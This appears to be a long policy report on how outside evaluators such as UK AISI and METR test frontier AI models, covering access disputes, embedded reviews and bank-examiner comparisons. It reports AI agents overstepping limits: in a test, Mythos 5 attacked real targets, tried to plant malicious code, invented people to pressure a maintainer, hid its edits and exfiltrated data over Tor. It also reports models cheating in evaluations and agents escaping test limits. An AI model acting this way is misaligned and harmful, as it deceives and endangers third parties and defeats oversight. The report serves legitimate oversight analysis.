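UK AISI's hacking tests are the clearest example of knowledge that carries over from one company's models to another's. Some of them use a cyber range, a simulated computer network that an AI agent tries to break into over many steps. Early in 2026 UK AISI ran seven models on two ranges it had built. Later that spring it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on its cyber tasks, and reported that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated attacks from start to finish. Once UK AISI had built the simulation, it did not need to know OpenAI well to get this result.

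The UK AI Security Institute can use the tests without a company's cooperation. It ran hacking tests on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. According to the institute's list of posts, they performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. In July, the institute and CAISI jointly tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, and found that it was worse at hacking than the leading American models.

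Testers who run a downloaded model on their own machines do not have to learn the quirks of a company's interface. But they may have no engineer to ask about a strange result, so they may underestimate a model they don't know well.

Results from the same exercise are also not always comparable. UK AISI found in 2026 that giving agents a larger computing budget changed how capable they appeared and how fast the field seemed to be advancing. It also found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. A new tester with access to a cyber range still has to decide what budget is fair and which solutions count.

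### The Mythos 5 test

Written procedures can also keep an outdated judgement in use. UK AISI discovered this in July 2026, when it compared a new cyber range with an existing one. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models, including 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers had given the agents open internet access. They had also switched off the companies' filters against hacking, which UK AISI could do as a "trusted testing partner".

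In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. UK AISI counted 19 such actions: 17 involved Mythos 5, and two came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the 19 were part of one long effort by one agent, so they were not 19 separate incidents.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented people who pressed the project's maintainer to approve the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier messages to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

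The institute's security staff noticed on 28 July that data was leaving through Tor, a network that hides the source of internet traffic. They stopped the runs within an hour, but the activity had begun three days earlier. Nobody had set up live monitoring for this evaluation.

UK AISI had been testing Anthropic's models since 2024 but did not expect what happened. It had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and, by its own account, did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It also had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because this had not seemed necessary before. Experience with older models may have made the testers less careful than newcomers would have been.

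Some of the instructions also mistakenly put off limits a part of the network that an agent needed for the intended solution. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in seven of the ten runs with these instructions. But UK AISI says the errors do not fully explain the behaviour, because in some runs the agent went beyond its task even with correct instructions.

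The institute published its report on 4 August and began turning the lessons into rules and software. These include tighter limits on internet access, monitoring during the test and a check that each task can be solved in the intended way. Its staff also set out to audit older evaluations for similar behaviour they might have missed. Future testers who had no part in the incident will be able to use these precautions with any company's model.

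### Mythos 5.1 and the American request

British access to American models had already looked uncertain that summer. On 12 June the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and its sister model Fable 5, according to the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. The department allowed a partial return on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June.

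The British government nevertheless presented the institute's access as earned. In a House of Lords debate that month, recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister said that developers respected UK AISI and "that is why it has early access". A committee of MPs was less confident, warning on 7 July that the UK "may not be able to count on its allies" for important technology, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*.

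On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting UK AISI test it first. In *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Kelly (2026) relayed the Financial Times' report that Anthropic had given access to similar American organizations. It was the first release for which Anthropic had left UK AISI out of prior testing. Anthropic said only a set of US organizations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to widen access. The Cabinet Office said UK AISI was still collaborating closely with the company.

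Politico reported a wider restriction on 24 September. The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until US officials had tested them. Politico's sources said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. The companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, adds that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to secure US systems before sharing models with partners, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model".

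That explanation leaves much unanswered. As Ticong (2026) notes in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Mythos 5 had also been available only to selected US organizations, yet UK AISI could test it. Neither Anthropic nor the White House has said publicly whether the request reached the company before it launched Mythos 5.1. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment on the Politico report.

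Mythos 5.1 came out four weeks after UK AISI's report on its predecessor, but the timing does not show that the institute lost access because of the report. Anthropic gave no reason and did not connect its decision to the findings, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026). The White House request also covered OpenAI, whose model accounted for only two of the 19 actions, and the official did not mention UK AISI's work in the explanation. Security may also have been a factor. After the July incident, Anthropic paused some outside hacking tests and tightened its controls on others, though it has not said this was the reason.

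### Testing since September

The restriction did not last long. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that UK AISI would keep its early access. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that he was "very confident" the institute could test the latest models. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

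UK AISI had some access to OpenAI's newer models even during the dispute. On 28 September it published a test of GPT-6 Astra, which attempted unauthorized attacks on the software supply chain in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. On 23 October UK AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of the Mythos 5 incident. Both found that newer models behaved much better than Mythos 5. Three days later UK AISI released two studies of biological AI, including one on whether coding agents could rebuild specialist tools from published descriptions.

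None of this shows which models UK AISI received before their release. When an MP asked in January whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute the same early access as Google DeepMind, Narayan replied that the government does not give a "running commentary" on the models being tested. By early December, Narayan's October assurance was still the best public evidence that early access had resumed, and no published result confirmed that the institute had since tested a new Anthropic or OpenAI model before release.

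### What a missed test costs

An evaluator that doesn't test a product before release loses its best chance to influence it. It can still find faults later, as Ticong notes, but the company can't use those findings to change the safeguards before launch. In the 2025 work on safeguards, by contrast, the companies repaired prototypes between rounds of testing.

An evaluator's knowledge of a company also goes out of date while the evaluator lacks access. In one of Anthropic's own simulations, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80 percent of runs and Mythos 5.1 in about 30 percent. A tester who relied on experience with the older model would have expected the new one to behave much worse than it did. UK AISI had no chance to check Anthropic's figures before the launch.

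General skills and codified methods survive a loss of access much better. In February, UK AISI had described an automated method for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, which it could use at another company the day after losing access to Anthropic. Relationships with Anthropic's engineers need not end immediately either. The two organizations worked together on the July incident throughout the autumn, so some staff presumably stayed in touch.

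The interruption is a weak test of how useful the knowledge was, because it lasted about six weeks, some contact continued, and nobody has published a comparison of UK AISI's work on Anthropic's models before and after. A longer break would be a better test, especially if the company rebuilt its safeguards in the meantime.

### Dependence on voluntary access

UK AISI has no legal right to access the models it tests. In July the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, praised UK AISI's technical ability but criticized its reliance on companies' cooperation, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The research group called for a regulator that could compel companies to hand over models and set conditions for their release. On 4 September the chair of the Commons science committee asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments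 were still enough. Another incident, in which OpenAI's agents escaped their test limits and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, prompted her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026).

An evaluator that a company can shut out has a reason to protect the relationship. Its staff may go easy on the company to keep an engineer's goodwill and because they fear losing access to the next model, even if no company has ever punished them for a harsh report. The more their expertise concerns that one company, the more they stand to lose by offending it. This problem existed before September, but that month's events made exclusion easier to imagine.

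They also showed that pleasing a company may not be enough to keep access to its models. If the reports are right, the White House could have kept UK AISI from testing OpenAI's new models no matter how well the institute and OpenAI got on. UK AISI regained access after diplomacy between the governments, which included lobbying by Narayan, according to the Telegraph. The institute may therefore have as much reason to avoid upsetting the US government as it does Anthropic.

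CAISI has less reason to fear exclusion. The American system of review before release is also voluntary, according to the Office of Senator Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). But CAISI belongs to the Department of Commerce, which had just forced Anthropic to take two models offline, so an American company would take a considerable risk by refusing to cooperate with CAISI. However, CAISI answers to an administration that wants American AI companies to succeed.

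A legal right of access would only partly reduce UK AISI's dependence on companies' goodwill. British law could not easily force an American company to share a model that the US government had told it to withhold. Compulsion could also make the company's engineers less forthcoming. Some of the laser scientists Collins studied answered every question but volunteered nothing, and a company could legally treat an unwelcome inspector the same way.

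The best reply to the worry about leniency is that UK AISI still published critical findings. It described Mythos 5's behaviour in detail and named the model. It published the unflattering result about GPT-6 Astra four days after Politico reported the White House request, when UK AISI's access to OpenAI's next models was in doubt. In October it also declined to endorse Anthropic's suggestion that improved training may have helped newer models behave better, saying it could not rule out that the models had recognized the test and behaved cautiously for that reason.

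The August report is weaker evidence of UK AISI's independence than the September and October findings. The attack had taken place in public, a stranger had already identified the code as malicious, and the institute had to tell GitHub, which hosted the project. Keeping quiet would have been difficult and, if discovered, very damaging. The later findings came from simulations and analysis that the institute could have kept to itself.

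Still, readers cannot tell from published criticism what an evaluator chose to leave out. Checking that would take someone, such as an auditor, who could compare UK AISI's private findings with its public ones. The institute has taken a small step in this direction by planning an independent review of the July incident. It intends to use METR, which now has its own evaluators working inside Anthropic.

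## METR's evaluators inside Anthropic

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. It has no government powers, so it cannot demand a company's documents, fine the company or delay a release. This report covers it alongside the government institutes because its repeated work at one company, Anthropic, is the best documented in AI.

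METR's *Updates* lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. In several, the reviewers describe what confidential evidence they saw, what they already knew from earlier work and why they withdrew an objection. The government institutes have published little of this kind.

### Objections settled in private

A risk report is Anthropic's own written argument about how dangerous its models are. The first one METR reviewed was about sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

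Anthropic had shown METR's evaluators an unredacted copy of the report, a draft critique by one of its own teams and sample data from its tests. The evaluators also questioned key employees in writing and on calls. They asked, for example, how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. Near the start, they had Anthropic fill in a checklist to confirm the assumptions their judgement would depend on. The checklist resembled one that METR had used to evaluate OpenAI's GPT-5.

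An earlier draft of the review contained 17 minor and 6 significant objections. The published version has 9 minor and 3 significant ones, some of them new. Anthropic had changed its report to address many of METR's objections and had answered others privately. The number of objections would probably fall like this in a good review of a well-run company. It would also fall if a company persuaded a friendly reviewer to drop them, and readers cannot see most of Anthropic's answers.

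METR made this easier to follow in March 2026, when it reviewed a second sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* marks the objections that METR dropped or downgraded after private correspondence. For instance, Anthropic had written that the new model was less inclined than earlier ones to refuse to help with AI safety research. METR wanted to know why, and withdrew the objection after Anthropic gave it an explanation that has not been made public.

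In another case, Anthropic had run an automated scan of its training tasks to see whether they rewarded a model for seeking power. METR reduced its objection from significant to minor after seeing more of the results. It also learned and published that the scan had failed on 4 percent of the tasks, which staff had then checked by hand only at a basic level.

Some of what METR learned in private reflected poorly on Anthropic. One published test measured how well Opus 4.6 could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than the published score suggested. METR became slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments. An expectation like that may influence which results an evaluator double-checks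 in the next review. This is one of the few places where tacit knowledge is visible in METR's published work.

METR again agreed that the risk was very low, though not negligible. It said it was more confident in this because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

### The critical review of May 2026

On 8 May METR published its review of a different argument, in which Anthropic concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development in any field. METR wrote that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion.

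Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative, and had overlooked the possibility that AI could add to the danger by substantially speeding up AI research long before it could do the research alone.

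METR still accepted that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, including its own tests of Opus 4.6. It would probably have disagreed if it had had only the evidence in Anthropic's report.

By then METR had been reviewing Anthropic's reports for more than half a year, and a reviewer who was growing lenient would probably not have been so critical. This is decent evidence of independence, although the criticism hurt Anthropic less than it might have because METR endorsed the report's overall conclusion. METR also published two versions of its review, one of the report as it first received it and one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and recommended the first to readers. If a reviewer publishes only after the company has corrected its mistakes, the public sees a series of clean reports and can't tell how many errors there were.

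The May review is also the clearest case of reviewers using knowledge from an earlier review. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the evidence they already had from their previous review, which included a version of the sabotage report with five passages Anthropic had removed from the public version, the draft of Anthropic's internal critique, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. A new evaluator would have had this evidence only if Anthropic supplied it again.

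However, METR could file all of this firm-specific, confidential material and hand it to a new employee, so none of it is tacit knowledge. METR also had some practice in judging this sort of argument, because in March it had objected to Anthropic's use of a small staff survey to show the limits of Opus 4.6. But a competent newcomer might have noticed the same weakness, since a small sample is not hard to spot.

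METR has meanwhile gained experience at other companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines the risk of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR drew on that report when it assessed Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before the September release from which Anthropic left out UK AISI. According to METR (2026), it also had scores for the model and its predecessors on 212 benchmarks (standard tests), an interview with an Anthropic employee and ten business days to run a few tests of its own.

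### The terms of October 2026

Until the autumn, Anthropic had a good deal of control over what METR published. It could edit METR's summary of the Mythos 5.1 assessment, although METR approved the final text. It could also have vetoed METR's fourth review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which appeared on 20 October and dealt with the risk of models acting against their developer's intentions in such settings. The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight because they saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments, but readers cannot know whether Anthropic would have allowed a much harsher review to appear.

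On 15 October Anthropic had announced new terms for future work. Six METR staff receive access close to an employee's, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six also have company equipment and a place to work in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about the company's systems. In effect, this admits that published reports have not closed the gap.

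The biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture also evaluate Anthropic, but they have less access than METR and narrower rights to publish. Anthropic acknowledges that it approves new evaluators' reports, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026). Anthropic may therefore give METR more freedom partly because the two have worked together for a long time.

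Outside pressure is another explanation. In September, Anthropic had signed an agreement with the White House in which companies promised to work with independent evaluators. The same month, a letter backed by neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton set conditions for embedding evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

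The negotiations were difficult. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", but both companies sought significant control over publication, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies feared that embedded evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having company employees observe the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

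Such rules would limit what evaluators learn as well as what they can pass on. Employees may be less willing to mention a problem to an evaluator while a colleague is observing. The general skills that evaluators acquire at a company are hard to separate from its secrets, so banning them from working elsewhere would keep both from spreading.

### How fast Anthropic's research is going

On 5 November, METR published its most ambitious work on Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. If AI helps build better AI, each new model could arrive sooner than the last, and outsiders would have less time to notice a danger and respond.

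The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held around fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens (credit for using its models), which METR used mostly to analyse data.

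METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of successive models rose before and after October 2025. A ratio of 2 between the later and earlier rates would mean Anthropic now makes as much progress in one year as it used to make in two.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
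|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same models, other analytical choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

Inside access improved this analysis by giving METR information that skill alone could not have provided from outside. METR had scores for models that Anthropic never released, and it knew when most employees had been able to start using them. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the newer unreleased models made a lasting change of pace look more plausible than a single jump. But METR neither requested nor received access to test the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's records.

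METR also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, but called that judgement substantially uncertain. In informal polls, Anthropic staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence, since a researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still wait weeks for the computers to run it. One researcher told METR that AI had let people try many ideas they would once have skipped, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speedup. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

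News reports left out much of the uncertainty. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year before. METR's conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, where the result can be clearly graded, and not every member of its team agreed with it.

METR published its fifth review on the same day, and it includes details that were missing from the public record. In its public report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the copy that METR saw, the central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2, according to Brinsa. METR calculated from Anthropic's private data that one leading indicator implied 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less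 than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Relying on METR's judgement

METR could freely publish its main conclusions about the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in reaching them. The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could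 show other companies how to go faster.

The concern is reasonable, since an account of what speeds up research at one company could speed it up at another. As a result, the most useful evidence about this risk is often what a company has the most reason to hide. METR's work had begun before the October terms, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this assessment, a much broader right than the narrow one it had announced for the embedded team.

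The published analysis of benchmarks is compatible with almost no acceleration or with nearly a tripling. METR settled on roughly a doubling, partly because of evidence readers cannot see. It says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. So a reader who obtained the redacted tables could repeat the calculations but might not reach the same answer. METR's staff had spent eleven weeks asking people at Anthropic what the numbers meant, and those conversations influenced how much weight they gave each piece of evidence.

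The report therefore leaves out two kinds of knowledge. Some is written down but secret, and Anthropic could release it at any time. The rest is closer to tacit knowledge, which METR would have trouble writing down even with permission.

Financial auditors also see records that investors do not, but they check the accounts against settled rules. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI has no equivalent. Companies do not make standardized claims about safety that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful system would try to escape human control. She concludes that safety standards cannot develop while everyone must rely on opaque judgement. METR says its assessment left the public relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

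METR had at least secured the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Otherwise, readers might have mistaken a heavily redacted report for a complete one. A second evaluator who saw the same evidence could provide a better check, but Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access than it gives METR.

Whether METR is independent matters more when more of the evidence is private, because readers who can't repeat the analysis have to consider whether METR's relationships influenced it.

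### The comparison with bank examiners

When Amodei promised in September to embed evaluators at Anthropic, he cited the government supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. The newsletter writer SE Gyges rejected the comparison that month in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), arguing that METR is too close to Anthropic, too small, and present only as long as Anthropic allows it.

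METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that the rules for accountants would bar many people with such ties from auditing a company. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that other critics have attacked evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long funded and staffed work on AI risk.

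METR still has these ties, although it is open about them and took some precautions in the November assessment. One member of the team had discussed a job at Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down, so METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Friendships could make an evaluator lenient, but people who worry a great deal about AI, and whose friends do too, might just as easily exaggerate a danger. Either bias would be hard to detect in a judgement based on secret evidence.

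Gyges also doubts METR's financial independence. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts tokens, which are worth money. It also received $10 million through a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research organization. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving had funded that programme. Coefficient's main funders are investors in Anthropic, according to Gyges, and Coefficient's former chief executive works there. Gyges suspects that the grant was always meant for METR but admits having no proof.

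Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in a company they assess or depend on it financially. METR seems to meet that standard in the narrow sense, since it announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. Free tokens probably matter little beside that sum, but it is unclear from the announcement how much of the money comes from people with a stake in Anthropic's success.

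The complaint about size is fair, since METR had about 35 employees in September and Anthropic has thousands. Two and a half full-time staff, or even six, can investigate a few questions well, but they can't watch the whole company. Hugging Face, the AI platform, is in early talks with Anthropic about evaluating it. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. Repeatable tests would especially help a small team, because others could rerun them without spending months at the company.

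METR depends on Anthropic's consent, and it has no good answer to critics who object to this. Anthropic chose METR and could end the arrangement, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its examiners, because they work for the government. Anthropic could also decline individual requests during the November assessment. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR could not require Anthropic to continue, so it reported what had happened.

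METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies. It has criticized them anyway, and Anthropic has kept working with it. That counts in favour of both, but the record covers about a year, during which Anthropic was publicly calling for more outside scrutiny. It is weak evidence of what would happen if METR concluded that a valuable model was too dangerous to release. In October 2025 and in March, May and November 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. It may well have been low each time, but the two have yet to disagree in public about a conclusion that would cost Anthropic a lot of money.

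Publication gives METR some influence. Anthropic rewrote parts of its first sabotage report after METR objected, and METR expected the company to correct the report criticized in May. Legal powers would help METR obtain evidence, but they would not resolve concerns about evaluators becoming too close to Anthropic. Resident bank examiners have such powers and have still been accused of being too close to their banks.

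### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI has divided the work among more organizations. According to its own account, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in mid-November. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

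Because OpenAI's assessors come from four organizations, they may be less likely to share one outlook or one set of friends, and a mistake by one of them is less likely to decide what the public believes. But an assessor with a limited scope may miss a problem that is visible only to someone who sees several parts of the company. Losing one of four assessors would probably embarrass OpenAI less than losing METR would embarrass Anthropic, so each of the four could have less leverage in a dispute over a redaction.

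METR is now the only organization with agreements to work inside both companies, so it is the evaluator best placed to show whether experience at one improves its work at the other. It could report, for example, how long each team took to find its first serious problem, without revealing either company's secrets. If the companies prevent the same people from working at both, METR's two teams can learn from each other only through the methods and general lessons they are allowed to share.

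## What bank examiners learn on site

The bank examiners whom Amodei cited as a precedent for embedded evaluators have far more power than METR. They work for a state or for one of three federal agencies: the Federal Reserve, the FDIC (Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation) or the OCC (Office of the Comptroller of the Currency). During an examination they interview a bank's managers, watch its operations and read detailed records that investors never see. They give the bank a confidential supervisory rating, usually from 1 (soundest) to 5 (weakest). A bad rating can lead the agency to order changes in how the bank operates, restrict its dividends and mergers, and in the worst case close it.

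Examiners often uncover losses that a bank has not admitted. Correia, Luck and Verner (2025), in *Supervising Failing Banks*, used confidential records of all US commercial bank examinations from 2000 to 2023. They found that banks were much more likely to revise an earlier financial statement right after an examination. At banks that later failed, such revisions could explain up to half of the fall in capital (the owners' money, which absorbs losses) over their last five years. It is less clear how much of this depends on visiting a bank or knowing it well.

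### Measuring what examiners add

A rating combines what anyone could work out from a bank's accounts, what the examiner learned privately, and the examiner's judgment of both. In *Bank Supervision as Information Production*, Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the public information from the other two. They studied 25,245 examinations in which the Federal Reserve rated 2,593 bank holding companies (companies that own banks) between 2005 and 2023.

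They first built a statistical model to predict each rating. The basic version uses the company's previous rating, its size, its profits, and its equity, securities and loans as shares of its assets. For larger companies and those with traded shares, they added up to 28 more measures, such as the volatility of the share price. By their account, the models explain 70 to 80 percent of the variation in ratings. They then rounded each prediction to a whole grade and compared it with the actual rating:

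deviation = actual rating − rounded prediction

If the model predicts 2.3 and the examiner gives a 3, the deviation is +1, meaning the rating was one grade harsher than expected. Beyhaghi and colleagues attribute the deviations to private information and judgment. If so, deviations should be larger when examiners have better access to private information, and they could go in either direction because a visit may uncover good news as well as bad. The results fit this prediction.

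| Comparison | Difference in the average size of deviations | As a share of the overall average (0.219 grades) |
|---|---|---|
| Off-site instead of on-site examination | 0.027 grades smaller | 12% |
| Examiner's office more than 50 miles away instead of under 25 | 0.033 grades smaller | 15% |
| Both together | About 0.07 grades smaller | About a third |
| Company with publicly traded shares instead of a private one | 0.042 grades smaller | About 20% |

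The effects of visits and distance are very small. Ratings are whole numbers, so an average deviation of 0.219 means that examiners gave the predicted rating at least 78 percent of the time. Differences of 0.027 and 0.033 amount to about 27 and 33 more ratings that are one grade away from the prediction in every 1,000 examinations.

One reason may be that the model already contains much of what examiners know, because its strongest predictor is the previous rating. Suppose an examiner discovers in 2010 that a bank's managers hide bad news, and rates the bank a 3. The prediction for 2011 uses that 3. If the model predicts a 3 and the examiner gives one, the study counts no private information, even though the examiner still knows something the public doesn't. The method measures what each examination adds, so it largely misses knowledge that an examiner has held for years.

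The study also doesn't measure how many years an examiner has spent with one bank. It measures only presence and distance, so an examiner who has known a distant bank for a decade still counts as far. Nearby examiners may also know the local property market, which would help them at every bank in town. The study provides little evidence about resident examiners, who work at the largest banks, because those banks are a tiny part of the data and most of them drop out after 2018, when the Federal Reserve stopped giving them numerical ratings.

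The result for on-site work is also less certain than the one for distance. When Beyhaghi and colleagues looked only at cases where a bank's examiner had changed, the effect of distance remained, but the effect of being on site was almost zero, at 0.003 grades. They suspect that too few banks switched between on-site and off-site examinations for this test to detect much. New examiners may also learn less from a visit than examiners who already know the bank, but the study did not test this. The on-site effect was largest, at 0.073 grades, in 2020 to 2023, when the pandemic made visits impossible for long stretches.

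A deviation may also be a mistake. In a published discussion of the paper, Rimmy Tomy of the University of Chicago noted that the deviations include random error and the effects of anything the model leaves out. Tomy also warned that predicting ratings first and then analysing the deviations can bias the results. The paper's May 2026 version includes a check that does both in one step, and the effects of distance and off-site work still appear. But the check cannot show how much of a deviation reflects knowledge and how much reflects error.

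The companies' later results don't settle this either. In the year after a rating one grade harsher than predicted, a company's assets were 5.9 percent smaller, and it held slightly more capital. But a bank has to respond to a harsh rating whether or not the examiner is right. Bad loans averaged 1.3 percent of assets, and they were 0.1 percentage points higher after a rating one grade more lenient than predicted. Beyhaghi and colleagues think leniency let risks build up. If examiners had been lenient because they had privately learned good news, bad loans should have been lower, so at least some of the leniency was probably misplaced.

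There is better evidence that examiners know something the accounts do not show. *Weighted Noise* (Agarwal, Morais and colleagues, 2024) found that examiners' ratings predicted a bank's later deterioration more accurately than a simple model using only hard data. However, more elaborate machine-learning models were more accurate than the examiners at narrow forecasting tasks.

### Tough at one bank, tough at the next

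Many examiners work at several banks, so Beyhaghi and colleagues could also check whether an examiner who is harsh at one bank is harsh at others. For each examination, they calculated the examiner's average harshness at all the other banks in the data. An examiner whose ratings elsewhere were one grade harsher than predicted gave a rating about a quarter of a grade (0.246) harsher at this bank too. The estimate accounts for lasting differences between banks and for the year. A bank's previous rating was unrelated to the harshness of the examiner it got, so harsh examiners do not seem to have been concentrated at weak banks.

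The average deviation is 0.219, so a full grade is a very large difference between examiners, and the usual effect must be much smaller than a quarter of a grade. Still, some effect does carry over from one bank to the next.

Some examiners may consistently give harsher ratings than others because they are better at spotting weak loans, or because they worry more about the same loans. Both would produce the same pattern in the ratings. To tell them apart, researchers would have to find out whether the tougher examiners were right more often. Even that would be difficult, because banks change course after a harsh rating, and if they avoid trouble as a result, the rating can look mistaken even though it was right.

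The evidence leans towards temperament. Beyhaghi and colleagues treat toughness as separate from information. When they removed each examiner's usual toughness from the analysis, companies still shrank by 5.6 percent after an unexpectedly harsh rating, almost as much as without that adjustment. So most of the response was to something particular to that examination rather than to the examiner's general toughness. In *Noisy Experts?*, an earlier version of their paper, Agarwal, Morais and colleagues found that the examiner's identity predicted departures from an algorithm's ratings. They add in the later version that moderate limits on how examiners weigh the subjective parts of a rating would make ratings more accurate as well as more consistent. If the differences between examiners mostly reflected skill, such limits should make ratings less accurate.

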